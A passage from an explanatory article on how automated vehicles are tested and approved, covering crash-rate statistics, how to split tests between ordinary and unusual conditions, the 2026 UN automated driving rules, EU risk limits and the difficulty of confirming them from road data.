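Even if the 93% figure is correct, it does not show that ordinary conditions are especially dangerous, because most driving takes place in them. If ordinary conditions make up 99% of driving, unusual conditions are about seven times as dangerous per mile, but at 90%, unusual conditions are safer.

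Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 548 crashes of highly automated vehicles with human drivers' crashes at similar places and times. The odds of a crash being at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated vehicles. Because the study compares crashes with other crashes and not with miles driven, this doesn't mean that automated vehicles crash five times as often at dawn or dusk. A car that avoided most daytime crashes and was only as good as a human at dawn and dusk would produce the same pattern. Still, the result is a good reason to include dawn and dusk in the tests.

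How a team should divide its tests between ordinary and unusual conditions depends on what it wants to learn. Suppose a car fails in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary interactions, which make up 99% of driving, and in 1 of every 100 unusual ones. Each group then contributes about half of the total risk. A team looking for faults will see 100 times as many failures per run in unusual conditions as in ordinary ones. A team estimating the total risk by plain sampling should do about 91% of its runs in ordinary conditions, because even a small error in the ordinary failure rate applies to almost all driving.

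### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that they belong to separate international agreements. Countries in the agreement covering Regulation No. 185 accept one another's vehicle approvals, while the other agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

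Manufacturers must show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Their evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads, and ISO/PAS 34506 can help them show that the simulation is credible. They present this evidence in a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. After approval, they must keep monitoring the vehicles and report serious events.

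The rules do not specify how much testing is enough. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets manufacturers choose evidence that suits the vehicle, but the assessor must judge whether it is enough. If a manufacturer reports running every scenario on its list, the assessor could ask what share of real driving the list represents, how many scenario types appeared only once in the recordings, and what limit the manufacturer puts on the risk from unlisted types.

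In a footnote, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Suppose a vehicle has 100 interactions an hour and 0.3% of them are of unlisted types. It would meet one of these about every three hours. To stay within the limit, no more than about 1 in 3 million of these encounters could be fatal, even if nothing else ever caused a death.

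By the 3/r rule, confirming the limit from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The EU scheme for small production runs allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving 10 hours a day would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The EU lifted the cap for automated valet parking in March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026).

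Approval therefore comes before driving records can confirm such a limit. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU rules shift part of the testing onto public roads and make the public subjects of "a continuously extended laboratory". Eriksson holds that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and technology after release. The regulation's text partly supports this view. For example, a manufacturer that departs from the listed scenario parameters must support its assumptions with data from vehicles in service.

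Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, but engineers can find many new types of event without letting software drive among the public. They can record these events from cars with human drivers, then recreate them in simulation. This works less well for situations that automated cars create themselves, such as other drivers' reactions to a car that stops unexpectedly. Discovering those requires putting automated cars in traffic. Regulators can restrict the number of cars so that a hidden fault endangers fewer people, but a smaller fleet also takes longer to reveal the fault.
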